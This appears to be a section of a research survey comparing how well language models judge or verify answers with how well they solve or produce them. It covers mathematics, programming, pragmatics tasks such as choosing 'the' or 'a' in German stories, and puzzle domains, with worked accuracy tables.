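Findings differ on how well the ability to judge carries over between domains. *RankJudge* (2026), which compares judges of long conversations, finds that their ranking is broadly the same in every domain. *VerifyBench* (2025) reports that verifiers have trouble generalising across scientific subjects. These results are compatible, because every model can do worse in one subject without the ranking changing. The ranking did change in the tests by Peng and colleagues, where GLM-5.1 was slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 on research reports but nearly nine points behind on coding.

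### When models judge worse than they solve

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (ICLR 2026) seems to contradict the findings that checking is easier than solving. It finds that models are often less accurate at verifying than at solving the same tasks, including multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. The models accepted correct answers more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and often missed small errors in nearly correct solutions. Giving them explicit criteria helped.

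Much of the conflict could come from how researchers measure judging and which answers they give models to judge. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems, accepts 95% of correct answers, and rejects 70% of ordinary wrong answers but only 40% of nearly correct ones.

| Answers to judge | Correct verdicts | Compared with solving | Gain from filtering the solver's answers, if its errors are of this kind |
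|---|---|---|---|
| The solver's own, with ordinary errors | 92.5% | +2.5 points | 7 points |
| Half correct, half with ordinary errors | 82.5% | −7.5 points | 7 points |
| Half correct, half nearly correct | 67.5% | −22.5 points | 3 points |

Every row uses the same model, which judges slightly better or far worse than it solves, depending on the test. In all three cases, its judgments would still improve the solver's answers. A paper that reports raw accuracy on an even mix of answers can therefore show a disadvantage where Lu and colleagues would find a gain.

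The comparison also depends on the model. If a model solves 98% of problems correctly, its verdicts can be at most two percentage points more accurate than its solutions, so strong models will more often seem worse at judging than at solving. Many results that favour judging come from small or old models, which solve fewer problems. Zhou and colleagues also showed that stronger solvers' errors are harder to detect.

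This explanation doesn't account for the missed errors. Pandit and colleagues found the same weakness when models checked olympiad solutions, with some models accepting most of the flawed ones. If a solver mainly makes small mistakes in otherwise good work, a verifier that overlooks them is of little use, however well it catches obvious errors. But tests with planted errors can't measure how often real solvers make such small mistakes.

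Task type may also explain some disagreements. Earlier work reported that models generate better than they verify. Davidson and colleagues, who studied factual questions, responded that the earlier work involved a different class of task and that the two need not share a mechanism.

### Judging and producing appropriate language

In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) compared judging with producing in pragmatics, the study of how context affects what people mean and what is appropriate to say. The 14 models they tested did both on the same items. Sieker and Zarrieß conclude that many models judge much better than they produce, but the support for this varies greatly across the three tasks.

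The first task used questions with a false assumption, such as asking the age of the current king of France. To succeed as a speaker, a model had to reject the assumption. As a judge, it had to say whether an answer accepted the assumption, rejected it or was unclear. On one dataset, Mistral-7B scored 2% as a speaker and 33% as a judge. But a blind guess among three labels is also right 33% of the time, so the second score isn't evidence that it could judge. GPT-4o's scores are better evidence, and they show it doing better as a judge than as a speaker on one dataset (63% against 38%) but worse on the other (78% against 84%).

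In the second task, models completed short German stories by choosing between two words, such as "the" and "a". People say "the sun" rather than "a sun" because there is only one. The models also judged whether completed sentences were appropriate. Random guessing would score 50% on both completing and judging, which makes this the fairest of the three comparisons.

| Model | Judging | Producing |
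|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B | 98% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 100% |

Ten of the 14 models were better at judging answers than at producing them. Most of the advantage came from sentences that needed "the", and it largely disappeared when "a" was correct. Many models tended to write "a" where "the" was needed, perhaps because "a" appeared earlier in the story, but judged it wrong in the finished sentence. A verification advantage can therefore come from a bias in producing answers, even if the task has no certificate and checking takes no less work than solving.

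GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 no longer showed this tendency. Both produced the right word every time and made mistakes only when judging, so their judging scores could at best have equaled their production scores.

In the last task, logical deduction, models as speakers filled in a colour that made a conclusion follow from the premises, and as judges said whether a given conclusion followed. Llama-8B scored 51% as a judge and 3% as a speaker, but guessing true or false would also give about 50%. Most models were near or below that level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 5% as a judge because it almost never replied in the required format. GPT-5 scored 100% in both roles.

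Many models were no more likely to produce the right answer for an item when they had judged it correctly. In the German stories, GPT-4o chose the right word for 64% of the items it judged correctly and for all of those it misjudged. Sieker and Zarrieß suggest that recognising a violation may even interfere with choosing the right word. The habit of writing "a" would be a simpler explanation if the items where "a" was right were easy to complete but harder to judge.

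### Features that occur together

The table compares the main domains on four task features. A dagger (†) marks features that occur together in a domain, so we can't tell from the result which of them matters. None of the verifiers in these rows had a reference answer.

| Domain | Short certificate | Errors easy to show | Stored knowledge needed | Answer format | Measured advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
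| Small Sudoku and 3-SAT puzzles | Yes† | Yes† | Little† | Open† | Larger gain |
| School and competition mathematics | Rarely | Often† | Some† | Open, one number† | Larger gain |
| 4-by-4 matrix products | Not at this size | After recalculating | Little | Open, one answer | Smaller gain |
| Tests of knowledge | No† | Rarely† | Much† | Multiple choice† | Smaller gain |
| Counting and copying | No† | After recounting† | Little | Open, one answer | Judging score below solving score |
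| Programming | No | With a failing test | Some | Open, many answers | Judging above solving in one study, often below in another |
| Summaries | No† | Omissions are hard to show† | Little | Open, many answers† | Judging beats critiques for choosing answers |
| Terminal tasks | No† | Spread over a long record† | Some | Open, many answers† | Small models and GLM-5.2 recover 22–74% of the possible improvement |
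| "The" or "a" in a story | No | Yes | Little | Two options | Most models judge better, but the two strongest produce better |

Comparing Sudoku with matrix multiplication comes closest to isolating one feature. Both tasks need little stored knowledge and have open answers, and a single mistake is enough to reject an answer. How easily errors can be seen may matter more than the certificate, the more obvious difference, because puzzles with 12 blanks are barely harder to solve than to check. A reader can see without calculating that a wrong Sudoku grid repeats a digit in a row, column or box, but has to work out a matrix entry to know that it is wrong.

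Varying the number of blanks would distinguish these explanations. Checking a finished grid takes the same work if the solver filled in 12 cells or 50, and the errors are just as visible. If the certificate matters, the verification advantage should grow as solving gets harder. Researchers would need to report the two acceptance rates along with the gain, because a solver will also make more mistakes for a verifier to remove when there are 50 blanks.
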